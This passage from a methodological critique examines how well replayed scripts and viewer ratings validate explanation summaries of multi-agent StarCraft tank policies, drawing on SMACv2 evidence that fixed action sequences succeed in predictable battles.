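| Script with "west, north" instead of "south, north" at step 4 | 88.1% | 19.26 |
| Script with "north, west" instead of "west" at step 8 | 69.9% | 18.03 |
| Script without spreading out | 19.8% | 14.30 |

The script won more than 99% as often as the policy, even though it left out every action that only one tank took. (The paper's abstract reports 93% of the policy's performance, but 93% is the script's win rate.) The changes also show that spreading out early is essential, which is far from obvious when watching the battle. None of the changes altered the order in which the tanks attacked their enemies, so the test doesn't show whether that order matters.

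A high win rate doesn't guarantee that the explanation is accurate. The script with the wrong move at step 4 still won 88.1% of its battles. A completely different plan might also win often, so the test should compare both the actions and the results of the script with those of the policy.

The bigger problem is that the script doesn't respond to anything that happens during the battle. The original policy might not either, or it might react to what the enemy does. If the enemy nearly always behaves the same way, both kinds of policy produce the same recordings, script and win rate. Wai and colleagues rate the tank battle as low in randomness.

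Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) found in *SMACv2* that many StarCraft battles are this predictable. They trained agents that could see only the time step and their own identity, so the agents had to learn a fixed sequence of actions. In several of the 14 standard battles, these agents won as often as agents with normal vision, and they failed to learn a good policy in only 4. The researchers also tried to predict Q-values from the time step alone for teams trained with QMIX, the method that produced the tank policy. In all but one of the battles tested, the typical error was less than 12% of the average Q-value.

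Ellis and colleagues then randomized the starting positions and the types of unit. Agents that could see only the time step failed in every battle, including those that agents with normal vision often won. A script like the one from MEASE would probably fail there too, because it might move a tank west when the enemy is in the west, or make it attack a unit that is out of range. Ellis and colleagues didn't test the tank battle, but its fixed layout has the same weakness.

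A harder test would use tasks that vary from run to run. Wai and colleagues already have two such tasks, the platform with the ball and a passage that two agents must get through together. Both place objects at random, and the paper rates them highly random, but it reports the replay test only for the tanks. If the script did much worse than the policy in these tasks, that would show the policy responds to its surroundings in ways the summary leaves out.

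*Policy graphs in action* uses a more flexible kind of replay. It builds substitute agents from a graph that links situations to actions, and checks the explanation by comparing the substitutes' behaviour with that of the original agents. Unlike a script, a substitute can choose a different action if the enemy starts somewhere else, but only if the recorded runs included a similar situation. It can also respond only to features included in the graph.

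### What viewers thought of the summaries

The replay test is weak evidence of whether the summary helps people, because a team can follow a script without understanding it. Wai and colleagues asked 31 people to watch ten tank games, first without explanations and then with them, and to rate six statements from 1 to 5. The median ratings for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction were between 3.8 and 4.0, and ratings were as high for the longer mission as for the short battle. In the 2024 study, Wai and colleagues had reported overall agreement of 86.67% for the short battle and 83.33% for the long one.

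These ratings suggest that people found the summaries readable. But one statement they rated was that the explanation contained accurate information, which they could judge only from the same video. Neither study asked viewers to predict what the tanks would do next or to spot a summary with a wrong step. The altered scripts would be a good way to test whether viewers can spot a wrong step, because a viewer who understands the strategy should be able to tell that tanks that never spread out will probably lose.
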